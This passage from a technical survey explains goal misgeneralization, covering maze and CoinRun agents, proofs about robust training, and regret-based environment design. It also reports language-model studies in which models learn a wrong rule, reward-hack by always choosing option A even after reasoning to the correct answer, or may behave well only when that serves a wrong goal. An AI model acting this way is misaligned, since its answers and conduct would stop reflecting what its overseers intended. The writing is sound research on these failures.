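Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's value depends on the weights of its features. Training on an object adjusts those weights until the object's value reaches a fixed target. As a simplified example, suppose all features are equally noticeable, which they weren't in the experiment. Suppose also that the target is 4, the weights start at 0, and an object's value is the sum of its two weights. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a weight of 2 each. A red cross is then already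 worth 2, so training on it adds only another 2, split equally between red and cross.

| Feature | Trained on red diamond | Then trained on red cross | Trained on red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The agent that trained on both would choose a blue diamond, worth 2, over a blue cross, worth 1, even though its latest training dealt only with crosses.

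The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, compared with 77.28% for a version given only the last stage of training and 87.10% for one given both stages but not their order. The earlier stage therefore mattered a good deal. Order mattered much less overall, although it had a clear effect when the two goals shared a feature. All these agents used the same architecture and learning algorithm in the same kind of maze, with one training run per agent, so it is unclear how well the model's results generalize.

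### Whether the agent really has a goal

Some writers object that a system has no goal apart from its behavior, a view that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* calls goal reductionism. On this view, training produces habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not sum up those habits as a goal. The essay uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, natural selection can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor thought this counted against the theory of natural selection. The essay replies that the frog has no precise inner goal to get wrong, and that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters in practice.

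Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only reflects how well some formal model fits the system. In their example, a mouse running toward cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or merely to claim it. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where "move right" and "go to the end wall" describe the agent equally well as long as the wall is solid. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. This favors "move right", although the critic, a companion network that estimates future reward during training, had learned to assign value to the wall. Other descriptions of the agent's goal would also fit this result.

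These arguments count against hidden, perfectly definite goals, but goal misgeneralization requires only that a goal inferred from behavior in some situations predicts behavior in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people anticipate how bears will act as the climate changes, whatever goes on in the bear's head. The maze agents are a more exact example, since scores from some of their choices predicted nearly 90% of their other choices.

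Such predictions have limits, even for a competent agent whose aim is known. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects ordinary patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models make the same predictions for ordinary patients but imply opposite treatments for the new ones, and an observer can't tell from past behavior which model the AI uses. In other cases an observer can at least rule out some decisions, most easily when the new condition was already common in training. If the aim is also uncertain, prediction can only get harder. The reductionist's reassurance therefore holds only to the extent that training has covered the situations a system is likely to meet.

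### Language models

The earliest example in a language model involved no training on rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

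*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models on them with reinforcement learning, always making option A the correct answer. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above chance, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models, including the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 family, were resistant to this effect.

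Several models still worked out the right answer in their written reasoning and then picked A. It is uncertain how often this happened. For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimate was 19% of answers when the reasoning was checked for the correct number, and 66% when a second language model judged it. By either measure, the model had kept some of its skill, but that skill no longer determined its choice, which fits the definition by Shah and colleagues. On the agents-and-devices test, "always choose A" looks more like a device, because it is a fixed rule that takes no skill to follow. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule than that it can give the model a goal it pursues resourcefully.

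The rule spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from a general-knowledge test, the share of A answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 27% to 77%. Further training on shuffled math questions only partly reversed the habit. Afterwards, the model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions in two of its training runs, a persistence similar to that of the maze agents.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme failure. They taught a small model to act half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B questions to zero, because the training had selected Alice. The researchers don't expect such constructed failures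 to closely resemble natural ones, and they describe the science of generalization in frontier AI systems as still at an early stage.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment alongside goal misgeneralization. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly across many others. However, the training data in these studies often consist of harmful advice or examples of cheating. Such cases fall outside the strict definition of goal misgeneralization because the training signal itself is at fault.

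None of these experiments showed a language model acquiring an elaborate goal of its own from ordinary training with correct rewards. Behavior that nobody set out to produce is also harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. It may have learned from other games that keys are worth having, but the researchers did not trace the habit to its source. They could also decode a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions from the model's internal activations. They consider such internal evidence necessary because a failure may reflect a lack of ability rather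 than a wrong goal, and because a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. They say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

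## Why robustness to dynamics leaves the goal undetermined

Designers use robust training to prepare agents for unfamiliar conditions, and goal misgeneralization appears in unfamiliar conditions, so robust training might seem to be a remedy. But an agent can cope with every change in dynamics that its designer considered and still pursue the wrong goal. The argument has four steps:

1. The worst case in a robust MDP ranges over transition functions only.
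2. Training therefore scores a policy only on states that some allowed transition function can reach.
3. Two reward functions that agree on all those states give every policy the same robust value.
4. So the robust objective cannot favor a policy that pursues the intended goal over one that pursues the proxy.

Researchers knowingly restrict the worst case to transition functions. *DR-SAC* (2025), which introduces a robust learning algorithm, acknowledges that the reward may also differ between training and deployment. It still assumes a fixed reward, on the grounds that the analysis of reward changes would be similar.

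### Which states the worst case can reach

In the river example, a state consists of the agent's position and the coin's position. The designer doesn't know whether the slip probability is nearer to 0.05 or to 0.3, but the coin stays in the same place for every value in that range. So the agent and the adversary never reach a state with the coin on the near bank, whatever they do in training.

The worst case depends partly on how the designer measures the distance between the estimated transition function and its alternatives. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, point out that under two popular measures, relative entropy and chi-squared divergence, the alternatives can lead only to next states that the estimate allows. The worst case can therefore make a rare event common, but it can't include an event to which the estimate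 assigns zero probability.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is less restrictive. With a limit of ρ, the adversary can move up to ρ of the probability to any state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this creates a different difficulty for an agent that learns only by acting in the training environment. Its example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. In training, an agent that starts in the good state always stays there. In the worst case, it moves to the bad state with probability ρ, and one of two actions then gives it a better chance of getting back. However long it trains, the agent never sees the bad state, so it can't learn which action that is. Data from a simulator that accepts queries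 about any state would remove the difficulty.

Likewise, an uncertainty set may include a situation that would distinguish between possible goals, such as a world in which the coin moves, even though the agent never trains in it.

### The proof

Call a step from s to s′ by action a reachable if some policy and some P in 𝒫 together give it a positive probability. Let R be the intended reward and R̃ the proxy reward, and suppose that they agree on every reachable step. Now take any policy π and any P in 𝒫. Every episode that can occur consists of reachable steps, so it has the same return under both rewards. The expected returns are therefore equal too:

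V(π, P; R) = V(π, P; R̃)

This holds for each P separately, so the lowest values over the whole set are also equal:

min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P; R) = min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P; R̃)

Every policy thus has the same robust value under both rewards, so the same policies are optimal, whatever the size and shape of 𝒫. The result doesn't depend on using the minimum, since each policy's average value over 𝒫 and its largest regret would also be the same under both rewards.

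*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a more detailed result for a single transition function. Knowing the exact return of every possible episode would still not fully determine the reward function. The reward could differ by amounts that cancel out over an episode, which is harmless because these never change which policies are best. It could also take any value on unreachable steps, which is not harmless.

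The agent in the argument trains on the intended reward R. The proof implies that any policy that is robustly optimal for the proxy is also robustly optimal for R, so it gets the highest possible score in training. This is goal-environment ambiguity with a set of worlds instead of one. Inductive bias again decides between the tied policies, so the proof shows only that robust training can produce the wrong goal.

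### The moved coin

In training, an agent that reaches the far end also gets the coin, so the two river goals assign the same value to every plan. At deployment they don't:

| Plan | Value if the goal is the coin | Value if the goal is the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: bridge, slip probability 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Training: bridge, worst case | 7 | 7 |
| Training: detour | 8 | 8 |
| Deployment: detour | −2 | 8 |
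| Deployment: pick up the coin on the near bank | 10 | 0 |

Robust training teaches the detour under either goal. An agent that pursues the far end is then unaffected when the bridge closes, because it has already learned to avoid the bridge. It takes the detour safely and scores the 8 that robust planning guaranteed under its own goal, but it scores −2 under the designer's goal, 12 less than it could have.

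### What varied dynamics can teach

Training under varied dynamics can rule out some wrong goals. Suppose an agent cares only about using the bridge, and values each attempt at 9 whether or not it slips. If the slip probability is always 0.1, this goal fits the training reward, because an attempt is also worth 9 on average to the designer, who wants the coin. At a slip probability of 0.3, an attempt is worth only 7 to the designer, who would prefer the detour. Robust training gives a lower score to a policy that keeps using the bridge, so it selects against this goal. The two rewards always gave a slip different values, but with a fixed slip probability only the averages affected the agent's score.

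Without such variation, a learner's data may fix only the expected reward of each action under one transition function. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, if rewards may depend on the outcome of a step, the expected values of the learned reward could be anything wherever the transition function later changes.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same fact. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that seeing an agent in the same state under different dynamics can be crucial for distinguishing plausible reward functions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and watch an optimal agent act in each case. Unless the agent is indifferent between all states, a few experiments reveal its reward function, except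 for its scale and an added constant.

This doesn't contradict the four-step argument. Someone who can choose any dynamics can put the agent in any state, including one with the coin on the near bank, but a designer who varies only the slip probability can't. Amin and Singh's observer also infers a goal the agent already has, which is easier than making sure training instills the right one.

To separate the two river goals, the designer would have to include worlds in which the coin moves. Suppose a flood may wash the coin to the near bank before the agent sets out, with a probability m of at most 0.1, and that the agent takes the detour whenever it crosses. An agent that pursues the coin earns 8 + 2m on average, and one that pursues the far end earns 8 − 10m. Their lowest averages over the possible values of m are 8 and 7, so robust training favors the agent that pursues the coin.

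But ordinary training with m fixed at 0.1 favors it too, with scores of 8.2 and 7. The useful information comes from including the coin's new position, and planning for the worst case adds nothing here. Pessimism can give a rare situation more weight than an average would, but it can't add a situation that the set leaves out. This fits the CoinRun experiments, where putting the coin in a random place in 2% of levels changed the agent's behavior without any adversary.

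Coverage helps only under two conditions, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. The designers must be able to train in levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one once they have identified such levels, and the reward there must be correct. They needn't know the proxy goal or the levels in advance. If the designer of the river agent had rewarded reaching the far end by mistake, adding the flood would teach the agent to ignore a coin at its feet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert, may be necessary if no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals.

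### Causal knowledge and its limit

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened in the world, as well as which events tend to occur together. The proof does not show that the agent would also know what its designer wanted.

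The proof works by reading the model off the agent's choices. An observer alters the environment by degrees and records the point at which the agent's best decision switches. In the river example, suppose that someone closes the bridge at random with probability λ, and that the agent knows λ but must choose a route before it finds out whether the bridge is open. A failed attempt earns 0. The agent should switch from the bridge to the detour when

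10(1 − q)(1 − λ) = 8

If the agent switches at λ = 1/9, its slip probability q must be 0.1. To work this out, the observer has to know that the agent values success at 10 and loses 2 by taking the detour. If it lost 3 instead, the same switch would imply a slip probability of about 0.21.

Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known, and they don't consider changes to it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* identifies this assumption as the gap in the hopeful conclusion, because an agent may have learned a goal that matches the training objective only in training. In the river example, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants the far end switch at the same λ, so the observer would recover the same slip probability from both.

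The theorem also implies only that a robust agent knows about the variables that affect its utility. The coin's position doesn't affect the utility of an agent that wants to reach the far end, so that agent could pursue its goal with perfect robustness without knowing anything about the coin. If an agent does well by the intended utility even when the coin moves, the theorem does imply that it understands the coin's role, but this case assumes that the agent already pursues the right goal in those situations.

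A world model alone doesn't determine a goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function defined over the model's variables, so the same model can serve any of these goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how any two of a world model, a goal and a policy determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. The paper's own theorem derives a model from the policy and goals of an agent that can carry out many different multi-step instructions.

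The 2024 theorem also applies only to agents that are robust to a very large set of changes, and only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. It doesn't cover ordinary MDPs, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.

Even a well-informed agent is hard to predict when an observer doesn't know its goal. Bellot and colleagues return to their medical AI and suppose that it has internalized its own notion of a patient's health instead of the measured one. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the AI's past behavior puts no limits on what it will prefer in a new setting. If the AI's own notion agrees at least 90% of the time when the measurement indicates health, its past behavior does set some limits, but in this example they are too loose to rule out either treatment.

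### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

Robustness may even increase the harm, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the researcher Paul Christiano, who calls failures of capability benign and the capable pursuit of an unintended objective malign. Robustness to dynamics prevents benign failures, but it can replace them with malign ones if the goal is wrong.

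The river example shows when this happens. Suppose the bridge is closed and two agents both want to reach the far end. One, trained without robustness, knows only the bridge route, so it gives up and earns 0. The other takes the detour and earns 8 if the coin is still there, but −2 if it has moved. If the coin has moved with probability p, the robust agent earns 8 − 10p on average, so robustness is a net benefit unless p is above 0.8. If the mistaken trip earned −100 instead of −2, robustness would do more harm than good once p passed about 0.07. Whether added competence is dangerous therefore depends on how often the two goals conflict and how much damage pursuing the wrong one does.

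The tie between goals in robust training is proved mathematically, but the claim about greater harm rests mostly on argument. In the closest experiment, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting task, they compared a competent agent with a disabled one but didn't vary how robust the agent was to changes in dynamics. The *RobustRLlib* benchmark compared robust and ordinary training, but it measured returns and constraint violations, which aren't enough to identify the goal a policy has learned. A direct test would train agents to different degrees of robustness in levels where the two goals coincide, then move the coin and compare the losses.

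## Training on the worst situations, by lowest return and by highest regret

A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy can be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal, as in CoinRun. But when such levels are very rare, an agent can fail all of them and still earn nearly the highest possible average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training with an adversary that searches for these levels. The adversary could look for levels where the agent's return is lowest, as in maximin, or where its regret is highest. In theory, only searching for the highest regret is guaranteed to find the levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal.

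### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

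A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are C-distinguishing. But if walls cut off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. Every policy earns 0 in such a maze, so training there can't penalize an agent for going to the corner.

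The danger comes from a distribution shift in which the fraction of levels that are C-distinguishing rises from α in training to β at deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and most harmful when β is close to 1.

### A long maze and a short one

Two mazes show why return and regret select different levels. In the long maze, the cheese is in the corner, but so far away that discounting reduces its value to 0.2. In the short maze, the cheese is close to the mouse and away from the corner. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns 0.9, while one that heads for the corner sometimes runs into it by accident and earns 0.3 on average.

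| | Long maze | Short maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Return of the corner-seeking mouse | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Regret of the corner-seeking mouse | 0 | 0.6 |
| Return of the cheese-seeking mouse | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Regret of the cheese-seeking mouse | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return puts both mice in the long maze. Both earn 0.2 there, so they score equally under maximin. An adversary that maximizes regret puts the corner-seeking mouse in the short maze, where it has something to learn.

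Maximin would prefer the cheese-seeking mouse if the other mouse never reached the cheese by accident, because their worst returns would then be 0.2 and 0 respectively. But adding a maze with the cheese walled off would make them equal again. Every mouse earns 0 in that maze, even one that never moves, so every policy is optimal under maximin.

Ordinary training averages over levels. If 1% of the training mazes are short and the rest are long, the corner-seeking mouse earns only 0.006 less on average than the cheese-seeking one. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average might produce either mouse.

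### What each objective permits

The theorems generalize this example. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds a policy whose value on the training objective is within ε of the best possible. Training might find any such policy, since the theorems don't model inductive bias.

If training maximizes expected return to within a tolerance ε, and α is no greater than ε, it might produce a policy that pursues the proxy optimally at deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. At deployment it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels.

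This result depends on training being imperfect. A policy that exactly maximized average return would be optimal in every level with positive probability, however rare. A policy that is within ε of the maximum can have regret as high as ε/p in a level that makes up a fraction p of training.

Because the policy can see which level it is in, one policy could in principle be optimal in every level, so the minimax regret (the smallest possible maximum regret) is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and its return at deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels deployment brings. If the adversary finds only nearly the worst levels, its error is added to the bound.

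The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so designers don't need to guess which wrong goal an agent might learn. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax-regret policy. But the theorem assumes a policy that is within ε of the optimum even in the worst level, which is far harder to achieve than getting within ε on average, and it doesn't provide a way to find one.

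A policy that is optimal for maximin return can misgeneralize if every policy earns a low return in some levels. The agent has to do as well as possible in those levels, but in the others it only has to match that low return. In the example, any policy that earns at least 0.2 in the short maze is good enough.

A regret bound also doesn't show how bad the remaining shortfall is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing results with optimal performance can't distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the regret bound ε is 0.1. An agent with a return of 0.9 meets the bound and is a great benefit if the world without it would be worth 0.3, but it does harm if that world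 would be worth 0.95.

A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, so harm in this sense needn't be catastrophic. To measure the degree of harm, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A minimax-regret guarantee would rule out catastrophe only if ε were small compared with the difference in value between the best outcome and such a course of events.

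### Building the adversary

Unsupervised environment design already included methods for training against a regret-maximizing adversary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this approach as generating training environments that adapt to an agent's capabilities. A "teacher" selects levels, and a "student" learns to earn reward in them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that domain randomization is the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value and so picks at random.

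Dennis and colleagues introduced the regret-based version in 2020. Its advocates wanted agents that learned faster and coped better with unfamiliar levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether it would also give agents the right goal, and tested it in three maze games modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is to go to the top-left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The cheese is on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and usually elsewhere in the others.
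- In Keys and Chests, the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the goals, while most with 10 keys and 3 chests do.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the base distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator.

Domain randomization trained agents directly on the base distribution. The second method, robust prioritized level replay, kept a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it drew new levels from the base distribution and estimated the agent's regret in them without training on them. In others it trained the agent on levels from the buffer, favoring those with high regret, and updated the estimates. High-regret levels displaced the rest from the buffer.

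ACCEL, the third method, also edits the levels it has just used, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and adds the edited versions with high regret to the buffer. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or dish or changed the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make variants of the distinguishing levels it had found, but couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

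Both regret-based methods require the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. One estimator takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level and subtracts its current average. The other, the "oracle", computes the true maximum by finding the shortest path in the cheese games and by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting items in Keys and Chests. Few real tasks permit such a calculation, so engineers normally have a worse estimator than the oracle.

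### Results in the maze games

Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in all three games when distinguishing levels were too rare. To prevent this, these levels had to make up about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, but in distinguishing levels they skillfully went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

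The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them trained the agent to seek the cheese when 1% of base levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. The best combination, ACCEL with the oracle, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. In nearly every case, the adversary trained the agent on distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the base distribution, as the theory predicts.

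Regret-based training took about twice as long to run, because the adversary must try out levels before selecting them. Giving domain randomization more time helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with domain randomization gradually learned the intended goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, these agents still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

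The thresholds also depend on which features are easy for the network to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish conspicuous. With one encoding of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Extra encodings of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 10% and 1% figures are therefore specific to these games.

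Some otherwise successful agents also failed in a test that moved the cheese around a single maze. They did not collect the cheese when it was in certain places, whereas a true minimax-regret policy would collect it wherever it was.

The maximin adversaries did far worse. The researchers changed the level-selection rule in both regret-based methods to favor low returns, then tested the modified methods in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. In the cheese game, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable, and this share fell to about 50% as distinguishing levels became more common. Walls cut off the cheese in only about 18% of the base levels with cheese in the corner.

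Agents trained this way did badly even in non-distinguishing levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. So the experiment showed a loss of competence, whereas the theorem concerns competent agents with the wrong goal. Excluding unsolvable levels would remove the most obvious cause, but the theorem would still apply to solvable levels with low returns, such as the long maze.

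### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret without the oracle. The estimate relies on the best return recorded so far, which can be far below the best possible return because high returns are hard to achieve by chance in a maze with only three chests.

Suppose an agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest in a maze where it could have opened three by taking a better route. If it has never opened more than one there, its estimated regret is about 0, although its true regret is about 2, so the adversary discards the maze. This problem affected ACCEL more than prioritized level replay, apparently because ACCEL could edit levels and so follow the misleading estimates further.

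A wrong goal may itself cause such errors, because an agent that consistently pursues the proxy rarely gets the high return that would reveal its mistake. That high return has to come from exploration, accidents or a second agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, as Dennis and colleagues did.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a different criterion, learnability, which favors levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. Nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralization when the 2025 paper appeared. It might have a similar weakness, since a level where the mouse never reaches the cheese would have a learnability of zero.

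Later work confirms that estimating regret is a general problem. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. Their new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, did better than existing ones. They aimed to improve generalization broadly, so its effect on learned goals still needs a direct test.

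These findings leave open whether regret training will improve as AI systems become more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect it to, since a more capable system should be better at finding levels with high regret. But more capable systems also work in larger environments, where regret is harder to estimate.

### Why training can stop at the corner

The theorem about expected return shows that an approximately optimal agent may seek the corner, but gives no reason why training would choose that agent. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a reason based on simplicity. They analyze an idealized form of Bayesian learning that favors policies with a low value of

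nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes the learner has seen, G is the policy's average regret in training, and λ is a measure of its complexity called the local learning coefficient. Regret counts in proportion to n but complexity only in proportion to log n, so a simple policy can win early and lose later. The switch to a more complex policy with less regret comes when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

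The corner-seeking policy has extra regret only in distinguishing levels. If those levels become half as common, the difference in G halves and the switch requires more than twice as many episodes. On this account, an adversary that makes distinguishing levels more common would make the switch happen earlier, although Elliott and colleagues trained their agents without an adversary.

They tested the theory in a version of Cheese in the Corner without internal walls. A typical agent went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change of stage. Estimated complexity rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages across 25 runs.

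In these runs, 60% of the episodes had the cheese in a random place, so the agent often faced situations that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. The corner-seeking stage appeared anyway, and an engineer who stopped training during it would have had an agent with the wrong goal. Some agents trained with other settings skipped the stage. The connection between the idealized learner and ordinary network training is still unproven, so engineers can't yet use the formula to decide how long to train.

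### Regret that no policy can avoid

The minimax-regret theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the adversary can end up choosing levels with that regret over levels where the agent could still improve.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) gives an example that combines ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the agent can't see which arm holds the goal, and it earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Choosing an arm at random earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 compared with a policy that picks the correct arm. No policy can guarantee a lower regret. In an ordinary maze, success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so even an agent that always fails has a regret of only 0.9.

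Once the agent chooses at random in the T-mazes, no other maze gives higher regret, so the adversary can keep selecting T-mazes. A policy can therefore ignore the cheese in every ordinary maze and still be a minimax-regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound for the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and the unavoidable regret at deployment. The 2024 paper proposes a stricter rule that in effect keeps the bound on the worst levels and then reduces regret in the others.

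### If distinguishing levels are out of reach

The guarantee covers only levels in the space the adversary can search. If all of these are non-distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy optimally has no regret in any of them, so it satisfies minimax regret. A better adversary can't resolve this goal-environment ambiguity, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes.

In the experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods also misgeneralized when the base distribution contained no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any, because the methods had none to amplify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese and the dish to random places, or change whether keys or chests were scarce. With these edits, ACCEL could fill its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevent misgeneralization, even though the base distribution had none.

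For this to work, someone had to let edits change the cheese's position. That choice is obvious in a maze, but for an AI system that works with people and computers, the feature that distinguishes the goals may be one that nobody thought to vary or that a simulator can't reproduce convincingly.

The generated levels needn't include every situation the agent will meet. In one experiment, the distinguishing levels always placed the cheese in a limited region around the corner, but some regret-trained agents learned to find it anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed for every region size.

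Such generalization isn't guaranteed, however. An agent might seek the cheese in levels that resemble the adversary's and keep seeking the corner elsewhere, like the model that Barzdukas and colleagues taught to answer or refuse depending on a question's label. Low regret in the generated levels wouldn't rule this out.

It may also matter when the adversary first finds a distinguishing level. If early preferences persist under regret-based training, as they did in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that has pursued the proxy for a long time may still favor it somewhat in situations the adversary hasn't covered. The maze experiments don't settle this, because the base distribution stayed the same throughout each run.

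### If the reward is wrong where the goals differ

Regret is calculated from the reward function, so errors in that function can make it misleading. Suppose the designer's reward is correct in the long maze, but in the short one it mistakenly gives 0.9 for reaching the corner and nothing for the cheese. The cheese-seeking mouse now has a measured regret of 0.9 in the short maze, and the corner-seeking mouse has none.

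With domain randomization and 1% short mazes, this mistake lowers the cheese-seeking mouse's average return by only 0.009, so training might not change its goal. A regret-maximizing adversary would keep choosing the short maze until the mouse learned to ignore the cheese. Regret training is effective against misgeneralization because it can amplify rare situations, but this also amplifies errors in the reward.

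The adversary may even favor levels with such errors. If a fault in the reward function lets an agent earn an enormous score in some level by bumping into a wall, every agent that does the task properly has high regret there. If regret is estimated from past returns, one accidental discovery of the fault would be enough to steer the adversary toward that level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage the agent to behave safely despite that uncertainty. The agent would then have to plan for several possible reward functions as well as several possible levels.

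## Planning for the worst reward function in a set

A planner can guard against a wrong reward in the same way as against wrong dynamics, by taking the worst case over a set. In a reward-robust MDP, the agent knows the transition function, but the true reward function R may be any member of a set ℛ. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over R in ℛ of E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

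where Rₜ is the reward that R assigns at step t.

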